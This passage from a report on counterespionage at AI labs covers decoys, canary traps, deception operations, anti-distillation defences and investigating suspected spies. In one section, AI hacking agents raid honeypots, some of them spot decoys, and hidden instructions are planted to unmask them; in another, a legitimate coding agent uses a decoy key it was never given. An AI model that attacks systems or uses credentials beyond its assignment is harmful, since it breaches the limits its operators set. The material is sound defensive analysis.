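Each decoy needs an owner and an expiry date, and the list of decoys needs its own compartment. Larkfield should replace a decoy when someone who knows about it leaves, or when it looks out of date, like a file untouched since 2024 in a folder that people edit every day. Twenty decoys that each take two hours to build and an hour per quarter to maintain would take 120 hours in the first year, about three weeks of an analyst's time.

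### Rippling's decoy channel

Chat channels can also be decoys, and a recent lawsuit describes one. Rippling, which sells payroll and personnel software, sued its rival Deel in March 2025. It alleges that Deel paid Keith O'Brien, who worked in Rippling's Dublin office, to pass on Rippling's secrets. Deel denies this, and the case has not gone to trial.

Rippling told the Irish High Court that it began to suspect a mole because Deel had tried to recruit members of Rippling's payroll team through WhatsApp and a journalist had asked about internal Slack messages on payments into Russia (The Irish Times, 2025). A security review showed that O'Brien had searched for those messages and, by 2 March, had made 4,213 requests to preview public channels, most of them on his phone. According to Rippling's *Lawsuit Alleges $12 Billion "Unicorn" Deel Cultivated Spy* (2025), he searched for "Deel" an average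 of 23 times a day over four months.

Rippling suspected O'Brien from its logs but couldn't tell from them whom he was working for. It therefore wrote a legal letter that mentioned a Slack channel called "d-defectors" and implied that the channel held messages of interest to Deel. Nobody had ever used the channel. Rippling chose this bait because it thought Deel was most likely to activate its spy when facing damaging publicity, according to the complaint quoted in The Tech Sales Newsletter's *Corporate espionage is a "growth hack"*.

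Rippling says it sent the letter to only three people: Deel's chairman, its head of US legal affairs and an outside lawyer. It alleges that within hours O'Brien searched for the channel for the first time. FindLaw reports that he also searched for the name of someone who had supposedly posted there.

If this account is correct, the search is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Someone curious about a competitor might search for "Deel" but would hardly think of "d-defectors" on the right afternoon. The search doesn't show which recipient passed on the name, or whether that person knew where it would end up. Rippling could have given each recipient a different channel name, combining a decoy with a canary trap. That works only if the recipients don't compare letters, and colleagues who receive a legal threat usually do. Rippling also had to be sure that none of its own staff who knew about the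 trap had told O'Brien.

On 14 March, court-appointed solicitors came to the Dublin office with an order for O'Brien's phone. Rippling says he locked himself in a bathroom, was told that disobeying could mean jail, and replied, "I'm willing to take that risk." He then left. Two weeks later, according to Fortune (2025), he said in an affidavit that Deel had paid him for confidential information about Rippling. The Irish Times' *Former Irish Rippling employee says he passed information to rival firm* (2025) reports that he also said a Deel lawyer had told him to destroy his phone, which he did with an axe, and to falsely accuse Rippling of helping with sanctioned Russian payments. The judge later decided not to punish him for breaching the court's orders, according to The Irish Times (2025).

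Deel says that Rippling pressured O'Brien into telling a distorted story and that he was really a whistleblower, according to Claims Journal's *Deel Sues Rippling for Defamation, Escalates Silicon Valley Feud* (2025). O'Brien's word alone would be weak evidence, since he admits making false reports and faced possible jail for contempt of court. The search log is valuable because it doesn't depend on his honesty.

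In February 2026 Judge Charles Breyer said in San Francisco that Rippling's racketeering and trade-secret claims could proceed, as Bloomberg Government's *Rippling to Advance Corporate Espionage Suit Against Deel* (2026) reported. The ruling doesn't establish that the allegations are true, since the written order, as quoted in Rippling's *Federal Court Rejects Deel's Ploy to Evade American Justice*, considers what follows "if the allegations are taken as true". In March the Irish High Court agreed to remove three Deel executives from the separate Irish case, according to The Irish Times' *Deel executives can be removed as defendants in espionage case* (2026).

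In the latest US ruling, on 25 September, Breyer refused to block O'Brien's testimony and sent Deel's most serious counterclaims to private arbitration, but let Deel pursue some of its false-advertising claims (Stan, 2026, *Deel loses bid to bar key witness in Rippling spy case*). US prosecutors have also opened a criminal investigation into the alleged spying, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in CTech's *Justice Department opens criminal investigation into Deel over espionage allegations*. Deel said it was not aware of any investigation.

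An AI company could copy Rippling's method, but it would work best against a competitor that reacts quickly. A foreign intelligence service might wait months before asking its source about a new channel, or never ask. American professional rules also bar lawyers from knowingly making false statements of material fact to outsiders, so the company should get legal advice on the letter's wording and on who should sign it.

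### Tests on human attackers

Bowen and colleagues tested their decoy documents on honeypots, computers set up for attackers to break into. Attackers did break in, and the test showed that the method was feasible, but not how many spies the decoys would catch among a company's own staff. In a related 2010 experiment, the team asked 25 judges to tell recordings of people using a computer from recordings of software imitating them. The judges were right 46% of the time, no better than guessing. Software can therefore make a decoy account look busy, at least to someone watching briefly.

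The Tularosa study is the largest controlled test of decoys on skilled attackers. Kimberly Ferguson-Walter and colleagues recruited more than 130 professional red teamers, people whom organisations pay to attack their networks and find weaknesses. Each spent two days attacking an identical copy of a simulated network under one of four conditions, which *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021) describes:

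| | Told there might be deception | Not told |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decoys present | Decoys and warning | Decoys only |
| No decoys | Warning only | Neither |

Both the decoys and the warning made it harder for attackers to reach real targets. Red teamers who believed the network contained deception were more likely to report confusion, self-doubt and frustration. Decoys and a warning together affected the attackers' behaviour most.

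But the warning also made the decoys less useful as alarms. *A Descriptive Model for Modelling Attacker Decision-Making in Cyber-Deception* (2025) quotes Ferguson-Walter's statistics showing that unwarned attackers scanned, probed and touched decoys significantly more often, and that attackers' experimental condition accounted for roughly 18% of the variation in alerts. Keeping decoys secret should therefore catch more people, while announcing them should slow attackers down. The red teamers were breaking in from outside over two days, so the results may not apply to an employee who has spent a year learning which files are real.

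The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has tried decoys in working organisations. In August 2024 it set out to collect evidence from at least two million false credentials and similar lures, 200,000 decoys in cloud systems, 20,000 inside organisations' networks and 5,000 on the open internet. By December 2025 it had worked with 121 organisations and 14 suppliers. It concluded that decoys can uncover hidden intruders, but that organisations lacked good measures of success and needed help to set decoys up safely. It did not publish a detection rate that other companies could use for planning. About 90% of participants said they wouldn't announce their decoys, although the Tularosa results suggest that an announcement can itself hinder an attacker.

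### Decoys against AI agents

Spies and hackers can now use AI agents to do their searching. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested decoys against agents in an isolated laboratory system containing fake records. In one trial, a small model ignored every decoy, found a real key that the system had leaked on another page, and exported the records in six requests. Once it had the key, it did not need to explore further.

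Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with an even smaller model, 20 under each of three conditions. The instructions told the agent where to look, so the test measured what it did with a known weakness.

| What the page contained | Records stolen | Agent cut off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Nothing, because the defender had removed the page | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Decoy key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

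Removing the real key stopped all the theft. The decoy key didn't reduce theft any further, but it identified the attacker in 19 sessions and let the system cut the attacker off. With only 20 sessions in each group, the true rate of theft after the real key was removed could still be as high as 16%. The models were also small by current standards, at 4 billion and 9.7 billion parameters, so a leading model might behave quite differently.

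Stronger AI agents may recognise decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a test of Rouxii, an AI hacking agent. When its instructions described the signs of a honeypot, it identified well-known free honeypots in 97% of cases, and in 19% without that description. A company should therefore build decoys that resemble its own systems instead of installing a standard product unchanged.

Other defenders change the decoys during the attack. One system, AgentSnare, adds false files and services in response to what an attacking AI agent has done. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents attacking AgentSnare achieved no real break-in on 15 test tasks, even with three attempts at each. Some researchers instead hide instructions in decoys to make an attacking agent reveal itself. Reworr and Dmitrii Volkov put such a honeypot on the internet and by early 2025 had recorded more than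 eight million attacks, of which only eight seemed to come from AI agents. That count predates the rise in AI-assisted hacking in 2026. Developers increasingly train their models to resist hidden instructions, as *Say Shibboleth* notes, so these traps may work less well in future.

A company's own agents can set off decoys too. In another of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate agent that already had the correct key found the decoy key, used it instead and lost its access. An engineer at Larkfield might ask a coding agent to fix a broken connection, and the agent might try every key it finds. Larkfield should tell its agents to use only the credentials it assigns them, and investigators should read the engineer's instruction before suspecting her. Ghifiardi's system cut off an account for only 15 minutes, which limits the harm from a mistake.

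### When a trap points to the wrong person

After an alert, an investigator should first find out how the person reached the decoy. Opening one file proves very little, because a colleague may have sent a link or a search for something else may have returned it. Copying a decoy key to a personal laptop and trying it at midnight is much harder to explain innocently, though even then a hacker might have taken over the account.

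Someone who knows about the traps can also use them to frame a colleague. A spy could open a decoy on a colleague's unlocked laptop, or photograph a colleague's copy of a memo and leak that. A canary trap identifies only the copy, so investigators need other evidence to show who leaked it. Longer codes make forgery harder. If 200 copies are marked with eight two-way variations, there are only 256 possible codes, and a spy could probably frame someone by changing one of the varied words at random. With 40 variations there are about 1.1 trillion possible codes, so he would need to see a colleague's copy to imitate it.

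Staff who discover a trap may conclude that their employer is trying to trick them. In December 2020 the internet company GoDaddy emailed employees an offer of a $650 holiday bonus, then told about 500 who had responded that they had failed a security test. It apologised after a public outcry. The email tested for carelessness and was not a decoy, but it shows how quickly a deceptive message can turn staff against those who sent it.

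Larkfield could tell everyone that it uses decoys without revealing where they are. It would promise that touching one by accident leads to a short conversation and no mark on the person's record. It would also rule out bait that exploits people's need for money, medical care or help with a visa. Above all, it would never create a fake channel for reporting dangers, because if staff discovered it even once, they would learn to distrust the real channel.

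## Feeding false information to a spying operation

In offensive deception, a company deliberately feeds false information to a spying operation to waste its effort, corrupt its results or learn about it. Unlike a decoy, which sets off an alarm when somebody touches it, this false material is meant to be taken and passed on. Governments have long experience of this, but there is almost no public record of AI companies doing it, and most of them would do better to spend the money on shortening their access lists.

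### What a deception can achieve

Wasting the adversary's effort is the safest aim, because it doesn't always require a lie. Suppose Larkfield spent three months on a new way of mixing training data, then dropped it because the early gains disappeared in large models. If a spy receives only the early results, all of them accurate, a rival may repeat the whole experiment.

Corrupting results means giving the adversary false information that damages what it builds, such as a training recipe with a setting changed so that the finished model performs badly. The adversary loses the money it spent on training, but anyone who later uses the model may also be harmed.

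A company can also use false material to learn what an adversary wants. If Larkfield shows a suspected spy the titles of three invented projects and he keeps asking about one, the company learns something about his instructions, even if nobody acts on the files.

Finally, a company can make an adversary doubt everything it steals. Suppose a spy sends home 100 documents a year and his employers learn that some are false. If checking a document costs $2,000, they have to spend $200,000 a year to check them all, even if only five are false. This doubt starts only once the adversary discovers the deception, and at that point false leads stop wasting its effort, so the company has to decide which effect it wants.

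### Running the operation

Operation Shocker, which the FBI ran against Soviet military intelligence for 23 years from 1959, shows how such an operation works. The journalist David Wise, who uncovered it, describes it in the C-SPAN interview *Cassidy's Run* (2000).

Planners first decide what the adversary should believe and what it should do as a result. American scientists had developed a nerve agent, GJ, that was deadly but too unstable to store in a weapon. The American planners wanted the Soviet Union to believe that GJ was worth having and to spend time and money trying to make it. Larkfield should be able to state its aim as an action by the adversary, such as "the rival spends two months testing the wrong data mix". Otherwise, it won't know whether the deception has worked.

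Next, they need a channel that the adversary trusts. The FBI knew that a Soviet officer played volleyball on Thursdays at a YMCA near the White House, so it sent an army sergeant, Joe Cassidy, to join the games. The officer invited him to dinner six months later. Wise thinks the approach worked because the Soviets believed they had found Cassidy themselves, whereas they would have scrutinised a volunteer. A company that has identified a spy already has a trusted channel, but must leave him in place to use it. Larkfield would need to move him away from real secrets without his noticing, which is difficult if his job depends on them.

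False material is believable only alongside true material. Cassidy handed over about 45,000 pages, including real secrets. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American military officers, approved each document, and Kirkus Reviews describes a secret Pentagon committee that weighed every true and false item. A company loses least by giving away true material that it will soon publish or that outsiders could work out from its product. Somebody who understands the research has to choose this material, as with summaries that leave a compartment.

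The company then watches for a reaction. The FBI identified all ten people whom Soviet intelligence sent to work on the case, which may have been more valuable than the deception. Larkfield might see the spy ask new questions, or a rival advertise jobs or publish papers on the same subject. A lack of reaction is hard to interpret, because the rival may have rejected the material, filed it away or started a secret project.

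Larkfield should write down in advance when it will stop feeding the spy false information. It might stop if the spy starts asking for something too valuable to give, if an honest employee begins to rely on a false file, or if the real secret becomes public. It then has to find and mark every copy of the false files, including those in backups.

### The Farewell operation

A larger deception followed in the 1980s. In 1981 France told the United States about Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel codenamed Farewell, who had supplied about 4,000 documents on the Soviet programme for stealing Western technology. The documents included a list of what the KGB's technology collectors, known as Line X, still wanted. In January 1982 Gus Weiss, an official on the National Security Council staff, proposed giving Line X altered versions of those products that would look genuine on arrival but fail later.

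Weiss writes in *The Farewell Dossier* that the CIA, the Defense Department and the FBI carried out the plan with help from American industry. He reports that altered computer chips got into Soviet military equipment, that a gas pipeline received flawed turbines, and that defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. The Pentagon added misleading information about stealth aircraft and space defence.

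Weiss believed the operation would "succeed even if compromised", because if the KGB discovered the trick, it would have to question everything Line X had collected. He also writes that nobody ever detected it. If that is true, his argument was never tested. He was judging his own idea, and he gives no figures for the damage.

The same documents produced clearer results when American officials shared them with NATO governments, which expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources. Weiss calls this a "mortal blow" to Soviet technology collection. By his account, exposing the spies may have done more than the deception.

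The pipeline explosion is the most famous part of the story, but it has the weakest evidence. The Moscow Times' *CIA Sabotage 'Helped Crush Soviet Economy'* reported a claim by Thomas Reed, another former official, that the CIA had planted faulty software that later caused a huge explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline. In his 2004 memoir, Reed wrote that a KGB operative had gone to a Canadian supplier to steal the software. National Security Archive's *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013) retells this but says that the archive, which collects declassified documents, had found no primary sources for it. Schneier on Security's *Story of Gus Weiss* (2020) questions whether the explosion happened at all, and Weiss mentions the turbines but no explosion. Given these doubts, a company shouldn't treat the pipeline as proof of what sabotage can do.

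In the Farewell operation, the CIA also had the KGB's shopping list, so it knew which false goods the collectors would accept. Companies seldom have such a list. Without one, Larkfield would have to guess, and might spend weeks on a false recipe that no spy was looking for.

### When the adversary believes too much

A deception that sends an adversary's scientists into a new subject may lead them to a real discovery. The GJ deception carried this risk, because a Soviet laboratory trying to stabilise one nerve agent might learn how to make a better one. According to the publisher's description of Wise's *Cassidy's Run* (Penguin Random House, 2000), the ploy "could have spurred" Moscow to create the world's most powerful nerve gas. Soviet scientists did develop a group of very powerful agents called Novichok.

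The link between the two is unproven. Wise conducted 450 interviews with about 200 people, but the army refused to release its file, and Kirkus Reviews thinks he tried to make the story more spectacular than it was. The public record also doesn't establish how much Soviet effort GJ wasted, so both the benefit and the harm are uncertain.

Another American deception probably strengthened the Soviet programme it was meant to mislead. In the late 1960s the United States falsely implied that it had a secret biological weapons programme. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises a history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, quotes them calling this "a horrendous mistake". They think it may have reinforced a Soviet belief that the Americans had never given up such weapons, and so encouraged the Soviet programme. That programme began in the 1920s, so the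 false information was at most one of several influences on it.

A company could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. If Larkfield convinced a rival that it was a year ahead, the rival's government might respond with more money and spies. A false lead should therefore make a project look slow or disappointing, or point to a problem that Larkfield already knows is a dead end.

### Writing false documents automatically

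A team at Dartmouth College tried an approach that needs no double agent. It hides a real technical document among false versions, so that a hacker who steals them all can't tell which to use. The team's first system, FORGE, made the false versions by replacing important terms with related ones from an ontology, a structured map of the concepts in a field. But few specialised fields have a good ontology, and building one is slow and expensive.

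Abdibayev, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Using Word Embeddings to Deter Intellectual Property Theft*, describe a successor, WE-FORGE, that doesn't need one. It works in four steps:

1. The software reads a large collection of documents, such as 10,000 patents, and gives each word a list of numbers called an embedding. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers.
2. It groups similar words into clusters, whose members can replace one another.
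3. It ranks the nouns in the real document by importance. A noun ranks highly if it is common in that document but rare elsewhere.
4. It replaces at least four fairly important nouns in each false version. It leaves the most important alone because readers would be more likely to notice a change.

The author can reject a replacement or type in a better one. The software also tries to change different words in each false copy, so the copies don't all look alike.

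The researchers tested the system on ten computer science patents and ten chemistry patents. Ten readers for each subject saw every real patent among 12 false versions and chose the three they thought most likely to be real. Guessing would put the real patent first 8% of the time. Readers recruited online picked the real computer science patent first 23% of the time, and computer science graduate students did so 31% of the time. In chemistry, where half the false versions came from the older FORGE, readers picked the real patent first about 12% of the time.

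The false patents therefore fooled most readers, but reading them still helped. A thief who tried a typical graduate student's picks in order, then the rest of the 13 versions at random, would need about 4.8 attempts on average, compared with 7 if all the guesses were random. The students spent only about 20 minutes on each set, whereas a state could have specialists study the documents for a month.

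Patents are easier to falsify than AI research. WE-FORGE changes only nouns, whereas much of a training recipe consists of numbers and code. A convincing false recipe would also need experiment logs and results that agree with it. *Controllable Fake Document Infilling for Cyber Deception*, by Hu, Lin and colleagues, improves the writing by replacing passages of different lengths with text that fits what comes before and after. *SPADE* (2025) describes how language models now automate false documents and other decoys, but the same models can help a thief find a results table that contradicts the text.

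### When false recipes are worth making

Dartmouth's *Cybersecurity Researchers Build a Better 'Canary Trap'* (2021) presents WE-FORGE as a way to raise a thief's costs. The increase depends on how much it costs to test each document. Suppose Larkfield hides its true training recipe among 19 false ones, and a thief steals all 20. The true recipe is equally likely to be anywhere in the order he tests them, so he needs 10.5 trials on average to find it, or (n + 1) ÷ 2 for n recipes.

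| Cost of one trial | Cost with only the true recipe | Average cost with 20 recipes | Added by the false ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $200,000 | $200,000 | $2.1 million | $1.9 million |
| $2,000 | $2,000 | $21,000 | $19,000 |

Even the higher figure wouldn't deter a state from stealing a method worth $300 million.

The delay might hurt the thief more than the expense. If each trial takes two weeks and he can run only one at a time, he needs 21 weeks on average to find the real one, more than a quarter of the method's 18-month useful life. A thief with enough computing power could test all 20 recipes at once, which would cost $4 million but take only two weeks. False recipes therefore work best against a rival that is short of chips.

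The thief also has ways to avoid expensive trials. Researchers often test a training idea on a small model first, and if the false recipes fail there, the $2,000 figure applies. He can also rebuild the true recipe by comparing the copies. Suppose a recipe has 40 settings and each false version changes four at random. Each true setting then appears in about 18 of the 20 copies, so he can take the most common value for each. Larkfield could change the same four settings every time and use each value equally often, but he would then know which four to test. A spy who works on the method already knows which recipe his team uses, so he doesn't need to test anything.

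Larkfield has costs as well. If an engineer paid $250 an hour spends ten hours on each false recipe, the 19 cost $47,500. One of Larkfield's own teams might also use a false recipe by mistake. If that wasted a week of a $300 million, 100-day training run, it would cost $21 million, so even a 0.5% chance adds $105,000 to the expected cost. Larkfield would be spending about $150,000 in total to cost the thief $1.9 million if trials are expensive, but only $19,000 if they are cheap.

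False recipes are therefore worth making only when testing them is slow and expensive, the likely thief is an outsider with no source on the team, and delaying the thief by a few months would be valuable. Few algorithmic insights meet all these conditions.

### Spoiling unauthorised copies of a model

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights, by collecting the model's answers through the public service and training a weaker model on them. This is called distillation, and companies often do it with their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of gathering more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

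Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence, and Anthropic also uses the case to argue for export controls on chips. The account does show that a defender can learn what a copier wants by watching it, without deceiving anyone. When Anthropic released a new model, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

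Anthropic also said it was developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for copying. One became public in March 2026, when the company accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. *Inside Claude Code* reports that Anthropic confirmed the leak and said the cause was human error in packaging the release, not a security breach. The code included an option to add false tool definitions to the model's instructions. A tool is an action the model can request, such as opening a file, so a rival that trained its own model on recorded exchanges with Claude might teach it to request actions that don't exist.

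Another feature replaced the text Claude wrote between actions with a summary, though the leaked version limited this to Anthropic's own staff. The code is evidence that Anthropic built these measures, but not that they ever made a copied model worse. The false tools were sent only if the program on the user's machine requested them, so a skilled copier could probably avoid them, and rivals knew to look for them once the code leaked.

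*Antidistillation sampling* alters the answers themselves. A language model writes by giving each possible next token (a word or part of one) a probability and then picking one. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) proposes favouring tokens that are likely in the ordinary way but would also damage a model trained on them. In simplified form, each token gets this weight:

w = p × e^(λh)

Here p is the token's ordinary probability and h is its harm to the copy, which the defender estimates with a small stand-in model. λ sets how much that harm raises the token's weight, and at zero the model behaves normally. Suppose one token has a probability of 60% and a harm score of 0, and another has a probability of 40% and a harm score of 1. With λ at 0.5, the second token's weight rises from 0.40 to 0.66, and its chance of selection rises from 40% to about 52%.

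The method also makes the original model's answers worse. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) reports that on school mathematics problems, the method reduced the copy's accuracy by about 40% when it reduced the original's by 20%.

Even that benefit may not last. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues continued training the copies by rewarding correct answers, as a serious competitor would. They tested three strengths of the defence, which cut the original's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. After the extra training, copies made under the two weaker settings did almost as well as a copy made from unaltered answers, and better than a model given the extra training but no copied answers. Damage from the strongest setting persisted, but only because that setting had made the original a very bad teacher.

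Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a commercial product. Their experiment used very small models and mathematics problems, so the figures may differ for a leading model. Still, a rival able to collect millions of answers can surely afford some further training. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that defences which examine requests in batches could work better, because copying is easier to recognise from the pattern of thousands of requests than from any single one.

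### Harm to people who aren't spies

A company could limit the damage to its service by altering answers only for accounts it suspects. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 belong to copiers, and its software flags 90% of the copiers and 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 21,600 copiers and nearly 10,000 honest customers. Almost a third of the people receiving worse answers would have done nothing wrong, and some might be using those answers for medical or engineering work.

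The true figure could be higher, because Anthropic found that services reselling access to Claude mixed copying with ordinary customers' requests. Blocking an account or asking for proof of identity is fairer than secretly spoiling its answers, because customers can complain about being blocked but not about bad answers they don't know they're getting.

False research can mislead a company's own staff as easily as a spy. An engineer may build on it, an AI assistant may quote it, or a manager may copy it into a presentation for the board. If it reaches investors, a publicly traded company could break securities law even though it meant to fool only a spy. Larkfield could reduce this danger by keeping a register of false documents with its general counsel. A lawyer would check the register before any public filing, and a senior researcher would do so before any large training run. Outside auditors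 and safety reviewers could also inspect it. The company would never falsify accounts, safety results or anything it gives a regulator. Like the list of decoys, the register would need its own compartment.

A sabotaged recipe wastes little of the thief's effort if the fault appears in the first small test, and far more if it stays hidden until the model is in use. By then, though, the model may be writing software for a hospital or controlling machinery. Farewell's planners wanted their products to fail after delivery, and some of those products went into factories. The theft doesn't justify such harm, because it would fall on the thief's customers and their neighbours. A company should use only faults that make training slower or more expensive, and never ones that weaken a safeguard. This limit makes deception less effective, which is another reason to use it rarely.

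The adversary may also retaliate. In The Moscow Times' *Farewell Dossier*, Matt Bivens argues that blowing up a pipeline would have fitted the definition of an act of war. The Soviet Union could have mistaken the blast for a nuclear attack or caused a similar explosion in the United States. He takes Reed's account as true, but the risk applies to any industrial sabotage. Supporters of the operation replied that the KGB could hardly complain about the quality of stolen goods. That might hold for a misleading memo, which a foreign service would probably blame on a bad source, but it is much less convincing when people could die. A humiliated service might also retaliate against employees' relatives.

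### What a company may do alone

American law gives companies a good deal of freedom on their own systems but very little on anyone else's. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to enter another person's computer without permission or deliberately damage it with malicious code. It exempts authorised work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but not victims who break into another computer to delete files stolen from them. Members of Congress proposed a limited exemption for victims in 2017 and 2019, but neither bill became law.

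The ban also makes sense in practice, because hackers often work through computers they have taken over. A company that attacked the machine holding its stolen recipe might disable a school's server. A booby-trapped document could also harm bystanders, since the company can't control who opens it.

Executive Order 12333, which Baker quotes, mentions deceiving spies, but it gives companies no powers because it governs government agencies. Cassidy could legally hand real secrets to Soviet officers only because the government had approved it. A company that gives a foreign agent real technical information may break export rules, and it may also weaken its legal claim to any secret it gives away.

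| Action | Can a company do it alone? |
| --- | --- |
| Keep false research on its own servers | Usually, if it prevents honest people from relying on it |
| Let a rival's spy find a real but abandoned method | Sometimes, after lawyers check contracts and export rules |
| Block or limit a suspected copier's account | Yes, under its terms of service |
| Secretly worsen a paying customer's answers | Risky, because regulators may treat it as deceiving consumers |
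| Plant code that searches or damages a thief's computer | No |
| Use an employee as a double agent against a foreign service | It should leave this to the FBI |
| Supply faulty equipment to a foreign state | No, only a government could authorise it |

An employee who plays a double agent also takes a personal risk that no company can manage. The FBI supported Cassidy for two decades, and two of its agents died in a plane crash while following another spy in the case. A company that suspects a foreign service should ask the FBI before feeding the spy anything, because a private deception could ruin an investigation the company doesn't know about.

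No AI company has publicly described feeding false research to a spy. The false tools in Claude Code are the nearest known example, but they targeted people copying a model through its public service rather than a foreign intelligence officer. Companies would keep a successful operation secret, so the lack of examples doesn't prove that none exist. Still, a board asked to approve such an operation would have no industry record of success to rely on, and should ask for a small trial that can't harm anyone outside the company.

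## Investigating a suspected spy and working with the government

Analysts can explain most alerts within a few hours. Some are harder to explain, such as an engineer using a decoy key from a personal laptop, an FBI warning that a foreign service has a source inside the company, or a hidden microphone. Early mistakes in these cases are hard to undo, especially if they alert the suspect.

### The first few days

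Larkfield would start by limiting knowledge of the case to about five people: the lead investigator, an analyst, a lawyer, a researcher who knows what the suspect could reach, and the executive who will decide what to do. It would usually leave out the suspect's manager, because the manager would have to act normally around the suspect every day. The group would avoid Larkfield's chat and email, since a spy with administrator rights might be able to read them. It would also record who learned of the case and when, to help trace any leak.

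The analyst then preserves the records. Many systems delete logs after 30 or 90 days, so Larkfield would suspend deletion and ask its suppliers to do the same. It would do this for the whole company so that an administrator who notices the change can't work out whom it concerns. The IT department must also keep the suspect's old laptop instead of wiping and reissuing it.

If staff find a physical device, they should photograph it before touching it and ask a forensic specialist before unplugging it, because some electronics lose part of their memory without power. The specialist copies the storage and examines only the copy. Everyone who handles the original signs for it, so that a defence lawyer can't easily claim someone altered it.

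A lawyer should direct the investigation from the beginning. US courts usually keep communications confidential if their purpose is to get legal advice, though this doesn't protect the underlying facts. The lawyer should also keep the investigators within the law. In 2006, private investigators looking for a boardroom leaker at Hewlett-Packard impersonated directors and journalists to get their phone records. Hewlett-Packard's chair resigned, and the company paid $14.5 million to settle with California. One of the company's own lawyers had run the inquiry, so Larkfield would have an outside firm check its investigators' methods.

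### Testing explanations and estimating the loss

Investigators should list every explanation that fits the evidence, then look for facts that could rule each one out. Suppose an engineer's account used a decoy key at midnight. The engineer may be a spy, but a hacker, a coding agent or a colleague could also have used the key. Investigators can find out within minutes whether the coding agent used it by checking the agent's log. If badge records and camera footage show that the engineer was elsewhere, someone else probably used the account. A person outside the team should argue for the innocent explanations, because investigators who have spent weeks on one suspect find it hard to change their minds.

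Meanwhile, the researcher estimates what Larkfield may have lost, using separate lists of what the suspect could open, what he did open and what he sent elsewhere. Larkfield should plan as if the suspect took everything on the first list until it has good evidence for a shorter one, since a spy can photograph a screen without leaving a record. The estimate should include meetings the suspect attended or could overhear, and go back to his first day at work unless the evidence supports a later date.

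### Cutting off access or watching longer

The company then has to choose between removing the suspect's access immediately and watching him to learn more.

| Question | Favours cutting access | Favours watching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What could he still take? | Weights or another major secret | Little that he hasn't already seen |
| Is he about to leave or destroy evidence? | Yes | No sign of it |
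| Is anyone in danger? | Yes | No |
| How strong is the evidence? | Strong enough to act on | It doesn't yet rule out other people |
| Could he lead to others? | He seems to be alone | He may have a handler or an accomplice |
| Can anyone watch him properly? | No | The FBI can follow him outside work |

A rough calculation helps the group explain its choice. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the suspect is a spy. If he is, there is a 20% chance that he will take another secret during two more weeks of watching, costing Larkfield $50 million. There is also a 25% chance that watching him will expose a second spy who would otherwise cost Larkfield $100 million.

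- Expected loss from watching: 0.6 × 0.20 × $50 million = $6 million
- Expected loss avoided: 0.6 × 0.25 × $100 million = $15 million

Watching is better on these figures, but cutting access becomes better if the chance of another theft rises above 50%. The 60% chance of guilt appears in both lines, so it doesn't affect which option is better, but it matters a great deal for how Larkfield treats the suspect, who has a 40% chance of being innocent.

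While Larkfield watches the suspect, it can reduce the risk by quietly removing him from its most sensitive compartment. A routine review of access lists is an honest reason for removing him if it also removes other people. Larkfield shouldn't feed him false research during this time unless the FBI agrees.

The FBI's pursuit of Robert Hanssen, one of its own agents who spied for Moscow, shows the benefits and risks of watching a suspect. In early 2001 the FBI gave Hanssen a new job in a bugged office, with Eric O'Neill, the former operative quoted earlier, as his assistant. O'Neill took Hanssen's electronic organiser from his bag so that technicians could copy it. Agents arrested Hanssen that February, after he left a package of secret documents for the Russians in a Virginia park. He had still been able to take those documents. The FBI recovered them only because a surveillance team was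 waiting, and no AI company has a comparable team.

At Larkfield, the head of investigations would make a recommendation, and an executive from outside the suspect's department would decide with the general counsel. If the suspect were an executive, the committee of independent directors would decide. If weights were leaving the building, the duty security officer could cut off access without asking anyone. The FBI may ask a company to wait, but it generally can't force the company to leave a suspected spy near its secrets.

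### The recording device at OpenAI

OpenAI faced these decisions in autumn 2026. The main public accounts are the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) and an FBI agent's affidavit, which Gioino (2026) describes in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*. Their statements about Abdulrahman Alfozan's conduct are allegations that no jury has considered.

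| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 17 August to 16 September | Alfozan asks an internal AI tool about meeting rooms, their calendars and where executives meet |
| 24 to 30 September | An account linked to his wife asks a chatbot how to build and hide an audio recorder |
| 28 September | Cameras record him near an executive conference room from 2:18 p.m. to 6:30 p.m.; the device goes in on about this date |
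| 30 September | Staff find the recorder behind the room's television, wrapped in toilet paper |
| 5 October | A new camera films him checking behind the television; security staff find a second recording board in his bag |
| 6 October | He collects the bag from lost property |
| 9 October | The authorities arrest him |
| 12 October | Date of his booked one-way flight to Saudi Arabia |

The room had no camera when the device was installed. Footage from elsewhere in the building showed Alfozan near the room on ten days in September, according to Gioino, though ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) says about six. He had no permission to use the room, but many innocent people must have passed it too. OpenAI says it used its own AI models to understand the device and identify the employee, then referred the case to the FBI.

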